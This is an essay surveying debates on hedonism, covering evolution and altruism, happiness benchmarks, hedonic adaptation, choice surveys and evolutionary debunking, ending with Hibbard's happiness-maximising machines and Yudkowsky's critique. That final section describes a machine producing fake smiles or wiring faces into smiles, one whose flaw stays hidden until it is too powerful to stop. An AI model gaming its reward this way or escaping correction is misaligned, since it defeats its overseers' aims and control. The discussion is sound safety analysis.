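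The fourth argument is the strongest. A hedonistic father helps his daughter only because he believes that it will make him feel better. Suppose he sits up with her for three nights and feels terrible, then leaves her alone on the fourth night and feels fine. People give up instrumental desires when they stop believing that the means will work, so if he learns from experience, he will want to help her less. An altruistic father's desire to help doesn't depend on a belief about his own feelings, so a bad night gives him no reason to stop.

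Stich thinks this argument is powerful, and he adds that the father could lose the crucial belief in other ways, such as by accepting a mistaken theory about feelings. A hedonistic father who lost that belief would stop looking after his daughter, except by accident.

### Beliefs that nobody can unlearn

Stich is still not persuaded, because the mind may contain what he calls sub-doxastic states, assumptions that work like beliefs but don't respond to evidence. One example is the grammatical rules that, according to the linguist Noam Chomsky, people use when they speak. Someone can have mistaken opinions about English grammar and still speak good English, because the opinions don't affect the rules. Another example is the expectations about physical objects that some psychologists think babies are born with, and which persist after people learn better theories.

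The father's mind may contain a fixed assumption of this kind, that he will feel bad unless he helps his daughter. His desire to help would still depend on a desire to avoid pain, so Stich would count it as instrumental. But no number of bad nights would remove the assumption, and the desire to help would be as reliable as an altruist's. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson's argument doesn't rule this out, not that parents are really like this.

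This saves motivational hedonism by making it very hard to tell apart from altruism. Suppose a doctor offers the father a pill that will end all his distress but leave his daughter crying. An ordinary hedonist who trusted the doctor would take it instead of going to her. The father with the fixed assumption might still go to her, as an altruist would, because hearing about the pill would not change an assumption that ignores evidence. Hedonism would then no longer imply that the way to influence him is to show him what will make him feel better.

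Armin Schulz, a philosopher of biology, defended the evolutionary approach in *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*. In a later paper, *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither* (2016), he emphasised the time and attention that decisions take. A hedonist has to work out how helping will affect his own feelings before he knows whether to help, while someone who wants to help directly can decide faster and with less attention. Selection could therefore favour direct desires even if both designs are equally reliable. Schulz notes that it might favour not only altruists but also people who care about repaying favours or following rules. A fixed assumption about how helping will feel could also shorten the hedonist's reasoning, so the advantage depends on how much conscious thought helping takes.

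Culture may matter as much as genes. Stich argues in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* that altruism could exist in some or all societies without a purely evolutionary explanation. Some researchers think people acquire ultimate desires from the norms around them. If so, we can't infer everything that adults now want from what selection would have favoured in parents.

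### A happiness that resets

Spencer thought that if motivational hedonism were true, selection would make pleasure a good guide to survival, and the two would eventually coincide. In 2007 the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker modelled mathematically what kind of pleasure selection would produce. They treated happiness as a tool for comparing actions. An earlier version of their paper, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, describes happiness as an innate incentive mechanism that leads people towards goals that favour genetic replication.

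Rayo and Becker's model in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) depends on two limits. Feelings can only be so good or so bad, and people cannot notice very small differences between them. Without these limits, happiness could rise with every improvement in someone's prospects, however large or small.

Suppose a woman's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can't notice a difference of less than half a point. She gathers between 0 and 100 kilos of fruit a week. If each extra ten kilos added one point, a patch of forest that averaged 52 kilos would make her only 0.4 points happier than one that averaged 48. She would not notice the difference and might keep going to the worse patch.

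Now suppose her happiness is 10 in a week when she beats a benchmark of 50 kilos and 0 when she doesn't. Luck adds or subtracts up to ten kilos, with every amount equally likely. The worse patch gives her between 38 and 58 kilos, so she beats the benchmark 40% of the time and her average happiness is 4. The better patch gives her between 42 and 62 kilos, so she beats it 60% of the time and her average is 6. That 2-point difference is easy to notice. In the simplest version of the model, a sudden jump in happiness at a benchmark is the best signal selection can produce.

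But the jump helps her only if it is in the right place. If she moves to a richer valley where the patches yield 78 and 82 kilos on average, she will always beat a benchmark of 50, so both patches will give her a happiness of 10 and she will again have no reason to prefer the better one. The benchmark has to rise to 80 for the patches to give her 4 and 6 again. She now gathers over 50% more at the better patch than she did in the old valley, and she is exactly as happy as before.

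The best benchmark uses everything that helps to predict what she could achieve. It includes her own past results, so she gets used to success. It also includes her neighbours' results, because if they are all bringing home 90 kilos, the trees are probably bearing well and 82 kilos is a poor week. Rayo and Becker derive both habituation and comparison with others this way. In their model, happiness fluctuates widely but keeps returning to its long-term average.

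### Why Spencer's convergence fails

Spencer was partly right, in that the patch that feels better at any one time is the one that yields more fruit. But we can tell little about how much fruit a woman gathered from the amount of pleasure in her life, because the benchmark for pleasure changes. Collins likewise says in *The evolution of happiness* that evolution did not shape happiness to rise and fall simply in line with fitness.

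A person who understood how her happiness worked could get more pleasure by gathering less fruit. Suppose the benchmark takes a week to catch up each time she moves. If she goes straight from the old valley to the patch that yields 82 kilos a week, she will feel 10 in the first week and average 6 in each of the next two, for a three-week total of 22 points of happiness and 246 kilos of fruit. If she instead spends a week at a patch that yields 62 kilos, then a week at one that yields 72, then a week at the best patch, she will beat her old benchmark every week and end up with 30 points but only 216 kilos.

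Selection would not favour the woman who made this plan. It might favour people who can't foresee that they will get used to things, and who go straight to the best patch because they wrongly expect to feel wonderful there for ever. *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities* develops a model in which the happiness that guides a choice differs in this way from the happiness that follows it. Its opening example is people who imagine they would be much happier in California.

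In Rayo and Becker's model, the resetting is an adaptation, so more time would not align pleasure with survival. Rayo and Becker start from the assumption that people follow their happiness, and they work out what that happiness would be like. Their model therefore does not show that people want only pleasure.

### How fully people get used to things

Psychologists call this process habituation or hedonic adaptation. *Hedonic Capital* describes it as people recovering from bad events and getting used to good ones. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and his colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won. The winners rated their happiness at 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the others at 3.8. But 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents rated theirs at 3.0, so the study does not show that people get used to everything.

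Later and larger studies also suggest that habituation is incomplete. The psychologist Richard Lucas followed people who became disabled and found that their satisfaction with life fell and mostly stayed lower. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported on Swedish lottery players who had won 5 to 22 years earlier. Large prizes increased winners' satisfaction with their lives, with no sign that the effect was fading, but had much less effect on how happy they felt. These results fit the benchmark model better for feelings than for life satisfaction.

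Habituation may also have a different cause. *Hedonic Capital* suggests that people have a stock of resources, such as friends, health and self-esteem, which they draw on in bad times and build up in good ones. On that account, a man recovers from losing his job because his friends support him, not because his mind has lowered its standard. Rayo and Becker's account fits better when only a person's expectations change.

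Gambling experiments support the idea that happiness depends partly on expectations. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and his colleagues asked people how happy they were at intervals while they made small bets. Their happiness depended less on how much they had won than on whether they had recently done better than expected, and the researchers found the same pattern among more than 18,000 people who played a similar game on their phones. These experiments measured how people feel from minute to minute, and the results may not apply to how they feel about a marriage or a career.

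In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022), Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan used computer simulations to test whether habituation is useful. Their programs learned by trial and error to get more reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Some programs were rewarded only for reaching a goal. For others, the reward also depended on whether a result was better than expected and how far it fell short of a standard. The second group learned faster and did better in many environments, because falling short made them explore. But they had less total reward by their own internal measure, which the researchers treat as happiness.

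The comparisons made the programs do worse when many options were about equally good or the standard was too high, because the programs kept looking for something better. The simulations support Rayo and Becker's general idea, although the benefit in them comes from exploration rather than from making small differences noticeable. Because a program's reward is only a number, the simulations can't show that human pleasure evolved for this purpose.

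### What people would choose

If people want only pleasure, they should choose whatever they think will give them the most of it. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They gave 2,699 people in the United States hypothetical choices and asked which option would make them happier and which they would take.

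In one case, the choice is between a job that pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves time for only six. In other cases, the choice is between a friend's company and an income, or between a concert and a duty.

The two answers agreed about 83% of the time. The disagreements were systematic. Some people, for example, would take the better-paid job although they thought they would be happier with more sleep. The researchers also asked how each option would affect other aspects of people's lives. Four of these helped to explain people's choices even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness: sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status. Expected happiness was still the best single predictor.

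A hedonist could say that the money would prevent future worries, or that people answered the happiness question with only the next few months in mind. Benjamin and others later asked people which periods and whose welfare they had been thinking about when answering such questions (*What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, 2023). The hedonist's objection may explain some of the disagreements, but it works less well for family happiness, since many parents would presumably admit that moving for a child's school would make their own lives worse.

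Hypothetical choices also have no consequences for the person choosing. In 2014 the same four economists published a study of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The rankings would help decide where they spent the next several years. The students also predicted how happy and how satisfied with life they would be at each hospital, and rated features such as its prestige. These features had different weights in the students' rankings than in their predicted happiness. Predicted life satisfaction matched the rankings more closely than predicted feelings did, as one might expect if people care about how their lives are going as well as how they feel.

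In another study that year, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot had about 4,600 people choose between small improvements in different parts of life. People gave a lot of weight to happiness, but also to family, health, security, freedom and living according to their values. In 2008 Becker and Rayo themselves had suggested treating happiness as one of the things people want, like good health or a car, rather than as a measure of how far they get everything they want.

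### The kinds of hedonism that remain

Batson's experiments count most heavily against the idea that people help only to get away from an upsetting sight. The surveys count against the broader idea that people always choose what they expect to enjoy most. Together with people's refusals to enter the experience machine, they make this conscious form of motivational hedonism very hard to believe. If it were true, sympathetic students, parents and medical students would all have to be mistaken about their aims in the same direction.

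A hedonist can say that the desire for pleasure is unconscious, as Stich's fixed assumptions allow. None of the experiments tests this version, because it makes the same predictions as its rivals. This also weakens it, because its only remaining advantage is that it explains everything with one motive.

A more modest hedonist could say that pleasure is usually our strongest motive. The 83% agreement partly supports this, although people may often expect to be happy *because* they will get something else they want. But the other 17% of answers need another explanation, so happiness is not the basis of everything people value.

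We can also infer little from the evidence about where our desires came from. A child who first helps for praise may grow into an adult who helps for its own sake, and experiments with adults would give the same results as if the desire to help had been there from the start. So all our desires could still have grown out of an earlier desire for pleasure, though studies of toddlers offer little support for this.

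None of this counts against evaluative hedonism itself, which is about what is worth wanting. It is a problem only for hedonists who follow Mill in using desire as evidence of what is good, because the surveys found that people desire purpose and their families' happiness as well as their own.

Habituation affects what a hedonistic utilitarian should do. If the woman in the rich valley is no happier than before, giving everyone more fruit will do little good once they have enough to stay healthy. It would be better to work on conditions that people don't get used to, such as some disabilities, or perhaps on changing the benchmark itself.

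## Evolutionary arguments for and against hedonism, 2005 to the present

People seem to want many things besides pleasure. Evaluative hedonists can accept this and still hold that only pleasure is worth wanting, but then they have to explain why so many people are mistaken about what is worth wanting. Since 2005 several utilitarians have looked to evolution for the explanation. They suggest that people may care about their relatives, reputations and achievements because such concerns helped their ancestors to reproduce, which is no reason to think that these things are good in themselves. Critics reply that selection explains just as easily why people think pain is bad.

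### The belief pill

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt a story from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The pill would have convinced you whether or not baobabs grew there, so your conviction is no evidence that they do. You should suspend judgement until you have looked it up, but you shouldn't conclude that the belief is false. It is in fact true, since one species grows wild in north-western Australia.

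An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill:

1. Causal premise: selection had a large influence on a certain value judgement.
2. Epistemic premise: selection favours judgements that help people to reproduce, whether or not they are true.
3. Conclusion: we are not justified in holding the judgement, unless we have some other support for it.

The causal premise is not enough by itself. Selection also shaped our eyesight, which we trust because animals that saw accurately did better. The argument therefore also needs a reason to think that getting values right didn't help our ancestors in the same way.

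Some philosophers apply the argument to every value judgement, or to every moral one. A hedonist can't, because she needs it to undermine our confidence in the value of friendship, achievement and knowledge but not in the value of pleasure.

### Street's dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street made a debunking argument against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever our attitudes to them. Many hedonists are realists. They think agony is bad and that anyone who denies this is mistaken, whatever else they value.

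*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) begins with patterns in what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have a reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should repay kindness. The opposite judgements are conceivable, but creatures that sought out danger and attacked their offspring would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some inclination to help those that have groomed them.

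Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies rather than finished judgements. Selection acted on tendencies like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and these influenced what people judged once they could talk and reflect. If human beings had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and women might not resent them for it. She admits that the details are speculative, but her argument depends only on the general outline.

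A realist has to say whether these pressures had anything to do with the truth about value. If they didn't, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which will get there only by luck. The realist may reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. But Street points out that we can test a value only against other values. If selection distorted all of them, the ones we use for testing are distorted too.

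The alternative, that selection favoured people who grasped the truth about value, is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one explains our value judgements better. The judgement that one should return a favour links a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface. People who made that judgement got more help later, and they would have got it whether or not anyone really ought to return favours. The belief that there was a lion in the grass, by contrast, was useful only when there was a lion, so we can't explain why it was useful without assuming it was true.

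In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the hypothesis Street rejects fail. A defender of the hypothesis still has to explain how grasping moral truths helped our ancestors more than useful habits would have.

Street gives up realism but doesn't conclude that nothing matters. One alternative she describes makes a person's reasons depend on what that person would judge after bringing her values into balance with each other. On that view, hedonism would be true for someone only if pleasure was the one thing she still valued for its own sake after doing this. The experience machine studies give little reason to expect this of most people.

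### Singer's selective use of evolution

Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian, wanted an argument that would discredit some moral judgements but not others. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he discussed brain-imaging studies of how people respond to a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Singer suggested that for most of human history people could harm each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and so evolved a strong emotional reaction to that kind of violence but not to throwing a switch. He thought it made no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

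This helps utilitarians, since many people reject utilitarianism because of cases like the footbridge dilemma, but it doesn't help hedonists in particular. Singer himself thought at the time that satisfying people's preferences was what mattered, and he accepted hedonism only later.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, applied the method to the conflict Sidgwick left unsolved between pursuing one's own good and giving everyone's good equal weight. They hold that we can rely on an intuition only if it can't plausibly be explained by evolution or some other process that works regardless of what is true. Concern for oneself and one's family fails this test. They think impartial concern for everyone passes it, because an animal that did as much for strangers' offspring as for its own would leave fewer descendants. On their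 account, people recognise the impartial principle through reason, which evolved because it was useful for other things and also lets people do advanced mathematics.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, doubts both parts of this argument. Selection may well explain why people give priority to their own good, but Sidgwick's egoist makes the much stranger claim that each person has reason to promote *only* his own good. A thorough egoist would probably have done badly in the small, close communities of our ancestors, so selection may instead explain why most people reject egoism.

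Kahane warns against "just not so stories", confident claims that evolution could never have produced a certain belief. Belief in impartiality, for example, might have evolved through reputation. If people choose partners by reputation, as Alexander suggested in his account of indirect reciprocity, someone known to treat everybody fairly would attract more partners. The belief might then have spread for reasons unrelated to its truth.

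### Why pain seems bad

In his main objection, Kahane grants everything de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about impartiality. If everyone's good matters equally, Ann should give Ben's good as much weight as her own when she decides whether to practise the trumpet. But if she has no justified belief about what is good for either of them, she cannot use this principle to decide.

Beliefs about what is good for people look very easy to debunk on evolutionary grounds. Street imagines a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would presumably leave few descendants. If selection shaped any value judgement, it surely shaped the judgement that pain is bad.

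De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that this explanation is plausible, but reply that if every theory of well-being faces the same problem, none gains an advantage from it, and we can go back to our other reasons for preferring one. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, then learn that they believe in his greatness only because somebody brainwashed them. The members should give up that belief rather than continue the debate.

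The problem may not affect the theories equally. Selection explains very well why people like sweet food and sex and hate being burned. It explains less well why a hermit would value celibacy, fasting and the contemplation of infinite numbers. If we should put most trust in the values that selection explains worst, the hermit's values seem more trustworthy than the hedonist's.

Many parents would say that their special duties to their own children are too obvious for any account of the belief's origins to cast doubt on them. A hedonist can say the same about the badness of pain, but if obviousness protects that belief, it should protect the parents' belief too, and then the argument against partiality fails. This objection seems decisive against a hedonist who relies on evolutionary origins alone.

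Jaquet (2018) looks for a way to save the argument for utilitarianism from Kahane's objection. One option is to say that what is good for each person depends on that person's own attitudes, since Street's argument threatens only values independent of attitudes. Utilitarians could then give everyone's good equal weight without having to show that selection led us to the truth about well-being. But they would end up as hedonists only if pleasure were the one thing people cared about.

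### Looking inward

To answer Kahane, hedonists need to show that people have a better way of knowing the value of pleasure than of knowing the value of other things. Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), argues that people know the value of pleasure by introspection.

Sinhababu starts with moral disagreement. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus's son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because, he says, they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu takes such cases to show that people disagree about fundamental moral questions, not just about the facts. If morality is objective, at least one side in every such disagreement is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error, and the usual ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. He concludes that we should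 give up all moral beliefs except those that come from an unusually reliable process.

Sinhababu argues that introspection is such a process as long as we use it to find out what our experiences are like rather than what caused them. Just as someone looking at a lemon can notice that the experience of yellow is bright, someone enjoying a massage can notice that the experience is good. Whenever he doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty and becomes convinced again. He thinks that people who consider sexual pleasure bad get that belief from guilt or disgust, which are unreliable sources. Since anyone else's pleasure would have the same quality as his own, he concludes that it must be good too.

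He also answers Street by arguing that selection favoured accurate introspection, because animals that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about their surroundings. He takes the belief that pleasure is good to be a by-product of that ability. If he is right, the epistemic premise of the debunking argument is false for pleasure, even if it is true for everything else.

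Hedonists need this kind of difference, but selection for accurate introspection probably wouldn't make us reliable judges of whether pain is bad. An animal benefits from noticing that its foot hurts and from wanting the pain to stop. It is hard to see what it would gain by also detecting that the pain is bad independently of its own reaction. Street could say that pain strikes us as bad because we feel an urge to get rid of it, and that we accurately introspect only the urge and the feeling.

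The comparison with the lemon has a similar weakness. Calling an experience bright describes it but doesn't imply that there should be more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism warns that a felt "quality" may be either a felt character or a value, and that having one doesn't immediately imply having the other. Everyone agrees that pleasure feels good, but whether that feeling is worth having for its own sake is a further question, at least if Moore was right.

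Sinhababu replies that goodness may *be* pleasure, as water is H2O, and that introspection and his argument from disagreement together are evidence for the identity. This would remove the gap between the feeling and its value. But the reply weakens the claim that we can detect goodness by introspection, because anyone who rejects the identity can agree with every report about how pleasure feels.

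Hedonists who don't identify pleasure with its value have a harder position to defend. Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), considers those who think the value of pleasure is something over and above pleasure and not part of the natural world. They face the old question of how anyone could know about it. As Carlsmith argues, direct acquaintance with our own experiences doesn't answer this question, even if we have it, because the value is supposed to be something more than the experience.

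Even if introspection reveals that pleasure is good, it can't reveal that nothing else is. We learn about our experiences through introspection, but we would not detect the value of a friendship that way, even if it had any. Sinhababu accepts this and says we should doubt other values rather than reject them, so his conclusion is weaker than evaluative hedonism as most people understand it. Someone who merely doubts that friendship is good in itself should still choose a life with real friends over an equally pleasant life with imaginary ones, for the reason Weijers and Nicholls gave in describing the freebie problem.

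In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, a guest essay for a website on utilitarianism, Sinhababu adds a second argument that would rule out goods other than pleasure. He proposes that something is good if and only if it should please every possible being capable of moral perception, and claims that only pleasure meets that condition. A pluralist will ask why knowledge or kindness shouldn't please all such beings too.

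### If pleasure is good after all

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, defends realism without claiming any special access to value. He asks what would follow if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who has them, and what would follow if not.

Suppose pleasure is good. Selection made people value useful things largely by making those things pleasant. A woman enjoys ripe fruit because her ancestors did better when they ate it, and because she enjoys it, she rightly thinks that eating it is good. Had selection made her enjoy chewing bark instead, she would have thought that chewing bark was good, and she would still have been right. So selection didn't need to favour people who could detect values. By shaping what people enjoyed, it made certain things good for them and also made them believe those things were good.

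Now suppose that pleasure is not usually good or pain not usually bad. Then people are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that a happy day at the beach is better than a boring one at the office. Many or most of our value judgements would be false. A realist who says so would be correct, and cannot fairly be accused of excessive scepticism.

Selection also inclined people to return injuries, admire altruists and favour their own group. Skarsaune thinks these influences are weaker, because people can reject them. Christians teach that people should not return injuries, and Nietzsche and some of his followers didn't admire altruism. It is much harder to stop believing that starving or breaking a leg is bad.

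Skarsaune's argument answers Street's claim that realists have only two possible explanations, luck and an ability to detect values, but it gives no reason to believe that pleasure is good. A debunker can object that he assumes pleasure is good, which is the point in dispute. However, he assumes this in only half of his argument and addresses the possibility that pleasure is not good in the other half.

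As he makes clear, his reply does not defend hedonism either. It fits other theories just as well. The Israeli philosopher David Enoch had used a similar argument in 2009, starting from the assumption that survival is good. Selection led people to value what helped them survive, and if survival is good, they were right to value it. The same evolutionary history would therefore support either hedonism or the view that survival is good, depending on which is assumed at the start, so it cannot help us choose between them.

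Hedonists also have to use Skarsaune's reply with care, because if only pleasure is good, selection would have led people to roughly the right list of good things but to a mistaken view of what makes them good. For example, a scientist who values discovery for its own sake would be right that making discoveries is good for her, as long as she enjoys it, but wrong about why.

### Whether pleasures have anything in common

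Street had anticipated an appeal to pain, and she asked what realists mean by the word. If they mean a certain kind of sensation, then a person could in principle enjoy it. A man with a broken leg, for example, might take a drug and come to like the sensation in his leg. He would still have good reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself would give him a reason to get rid of it. (Some patients do report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it.) If realists instead say that a sensation counts as pain only if the person who has it is against it, then its badness depends on that person's attitude, so it isn't independent of attitudes in the way realism requires. Street thinks a similar argument applies to pleasure.

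Skarsaune objects that Street fails to distinguish disliking a sensation from believing that one has a reason to stop it or believing that it is bad. Animals that have no such beliefs can still be in pain. Realists like Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel accept that pain involves disliking something or wanting it to stop. They claim only that pain is bad whatever anyone *believes* about its value. This seems a good answer, although it means that realists and Street disagree about less than her argument suggests.

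The exchange raises a problem for hedonists about what pleasure is. If pleasure is the only good, it must be present in having a drink after a long walk, solving an equation and reminiscing with old friends, but these experiences don't obviously feel alike.

In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), the hedonist Roger Crisp says that pleasant experiences all share the quality of "feeling good". He compares this quality to being coloured. Red things and blue things look different, but both are coloured, and nobody expects to find a patch of colour that is no particular colour. Similarly, we shouldn't expect to find a separate sensation of pleasantness in everything we enjoy.

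Fred Feldman, an American philosopher who also defends hedonism, writes in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) that pleasures have "just about nothing in common phenomenologically", meaning in how they feel. He thinks an attitude unites them. A man can take pleasure in the warmth of a bath or in the fact that his daughter has passed her exam, and in the second case he needn't have any particular sensation.

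If Feldman is right that pleasure is an attitude, hedonists can be more flexible, because an attitude is about something and we can ask whether that thing is real or deserves to please anyone. Feldman describes a version of hedonism on which pleasure in something false is worth less. For example, the businessman whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him might get 10 units of pleasure from believing them. If false pleasures count for a tenth of their usual value, his life gains 1 unit, while a man who gets the same pleasure from a family that really loves him gains 10. This agrees with what most people say about the two men. But the men feel exactly the same, and a fact about other people makes one life better than the other. A pluralist could fairly say that this version of hedonism is the same as her own view.

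Feldman's approach also makes it harder to explain why pleasure should be the only good. Gregory describes a related worry, that an experience is positive only because the person having it wants to have it. If wanting explains why a warm bath is good for someone, then getting other things she wants, such as loyal friends, should be good for her too. Hedonism would then become the view that what is good for people is getting what they want. A hedonist could answer that wants about one's own experiences have special importance, but would need to explain why.

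Crisp's view avoids this difficulty and suits Sinhababu's argument better, since it is easier to detect a feeling by introspection than to establish what an attitude is worth. But Crisp and Feldman both introspected and disagreed about whether pleasures share a common feeling. If two careful hedonists can't settle that question by introspection, it is risky to rely on it for something as subtle as the objective value of pleasure. Sinhababu sides with Crisp, but says that if Feldman is right about the feelings, there may be several kinds of pleasure, each with its own kind of goodness. Hedonists would then have a list of goods too, and would have to explain how to weigh them against each other.

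### Whether hedonism explains more than a list

Even if no single argument establishes hedonism, it might still be the best explanation of our judgements taken together. Torture, depression and headaches are all bad for people, and they all feel bad. Gregory also points out that it is difficult to think of a time when your life was going badly but you felt great. Pluralists have to explain why some things are on their lists and others are not. A hedonist can say that friendship, knowledge and health are on the list because people enjoy them or because they lead to enjoyment.

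Hedonism also explains why things can go well or badly for people but not for cars, solar systems or numbers, which don't feel anything. The only reason we aren't sure whether things can go well for a lobster is that we don't know whether lobsters are conscious.

Gregory adds an example in which your brother has moved to Australia and can't be reached. In one day he enjoys a party, breaks his arm, gets treatment for the pain, hears that he is dying of cancer and then hears that doctors can cure him. If his fortunes affect how well your life is going, then your life got better and worse several times that day without your noticing. Many people find this absurd. But someone who thinks that only experiences can affect how well a life goes is already close to hedonism, so the example may not persuade anybody else.

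Pluralists can explain much of this too. They can say, as Moore suggested, that nothing is good for a creature without some conscious enjoyment, but that enjoyment is worth more when it comes from real friendship or knowledge. Cars and numbers then have no well-being because they enjoy nothing, and the brother's bad day does you no harm until you hear about it. This theory is more complicated than hedonism, but it also fits the usual judgement about the deceived businessman.

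According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an argument for hedonism based on unity must assume that we have better grounds for valuing pleasure than for valuing anything else, and that assumption needs its own argument. Unity is also only one of several merits a theory can have, as with theories of motivation. If hedonism gives the wrong answer about the businessman, its unity may not make up for that.

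The dispute therefore depends on whether we should trust our judgements about such cases, and some hedonists again appeal to evolution to question them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute the reluctance to enter the experience machine partly to status quo bias. Crisp suggests that our high regard for accomplishment originated in the unreflective social life of our distant ancestors. This is plausible, since groups that honoured their best hunters would probably have had more food.

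Sigmund Freud had cancer of the jaw for his last sixteen years, and is supposed to have refused painkillers because they would have clouded his thinking and kept him from working. If accomplishment is good in itself, he may have chosen well even if his suffering outweighed his enjoyment. Crisp can say that Freud got great satisfaction from his work, and that without it his choice would have been foolish. He can also say that anyone who still admires the choice has inherited an admiration for accomplishment that was useful to their ancestors. But Freud's wish to avoid pain was useful to his ancestors too, so a hedonist who discounts the admiration because of its origin has to explain why the pain should still count.

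## What a machine built to maximise happiness or fitness would do, 2001 to 2020

Habits, friends and laws restrain a person who believes that only pleasure is good, so the belief alone seldom determines much of what she does. A powerful machine might have only that one value to guide it. Since 2001, writers on artificial intelligence have imagined such machines to work out what would happen if something pursued a single value without restraint.

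### Hibbard's loving machines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to build machines that value human happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a century and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He didn't want to control them with laws, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

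Hibbard preferred to give the machines an emotion like love. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, with human happiness as the reward and unhappiness as the punishment. These machines would also learn to predict happiness, which would let them plan for it.

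Hibbard saw a danger in reducing a machine's values to a single number. Suppose a machine maximises average happiness, and five people score 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3 out of 10. Their average is 7, but if the unhappy person dies, it rises to 8. Hibbard thought the machine should be more like a mother, who values each of her children and concentrates on whichever one needs her most.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, suggested counting dead people as maximally unhappy. The death in the example would then lower the average to 6.4. He also suggested that machines should try to help the least happy people first. These ideas don't fit together well, because once anybody has died, the least happy person is someone the machine can't help. Hibbard noticed a similar problem with living people whom nobody can console, and hoped that a superintelligence would find a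 way.

### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky objected that a machine could produce the signs of happiness without making anyone happy. In an email exchange in May 2003, he predicted that Hibbard's machine would make "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In a book chapter he circulated in 2006, the machine instead filled the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. He argued that while the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its designers would see nothing wrong until it was too powerful to stop.

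Hibbard replied in 2003 that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and promote those things. A baby starts out liking warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love its mother. Hibbard loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but he never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This describes Hibbard well but may not describe his machine. If a machine learns that friendship makes people smile, it has a reason to promote friendship as a means. Once it finds an easier way to produce smiles, that reason is gone, just as the person in Yudkowsky's chocolate example has no use for the car keys after the earthquake. Hibbard would reject the doll because he loves his wife, not just the sound of her voice. He needed to explain how the machine would come to value people's friendships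 in the same way.

In June 2006 Hibbard gave a different answer. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build a system that recognises human expressions better than people do, and that this system will not mistake a molecular picture for a person.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, but denied that it would therefore put them in different categories. Suppose every picture has three squares, each either black or white. There are eight possible pictures, and 256 ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels five of the pictures, eight of those ways fit all her labels but differ from one another on the remaining three pictures. A program has to choose among these eight by some further rule, such as preferring the simplest, and it may not choose the one the teacher had in mind.

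The problem is far worse with real pictures. Yudkowsky points out in *Magical Categories* (2008) that there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white images, so a teacher can label only a tiny fraction of them. If she never shows the machine a molecular face, her labels fit "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" equally well.

He illustrates this with an old story, which he admits may not be true, about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot tanks among trees. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network learned to recognise the weather. In his 2006 email he adds that researchers who wanted to detect the weather could have used the same photographs and been annoyed to get a tank detector. Neither network would be stupid, and a bigger one might do the same thing.

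Better training could probably prevent the molecular faces, because the teacher could show the machine dolls, drawings and statues labelled as non-smiles. But Yudkowsky thought even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would be disastrous, since it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then copy them. This seems the stronger objection, because it doesn't depend on any mistake in recognising smiles.

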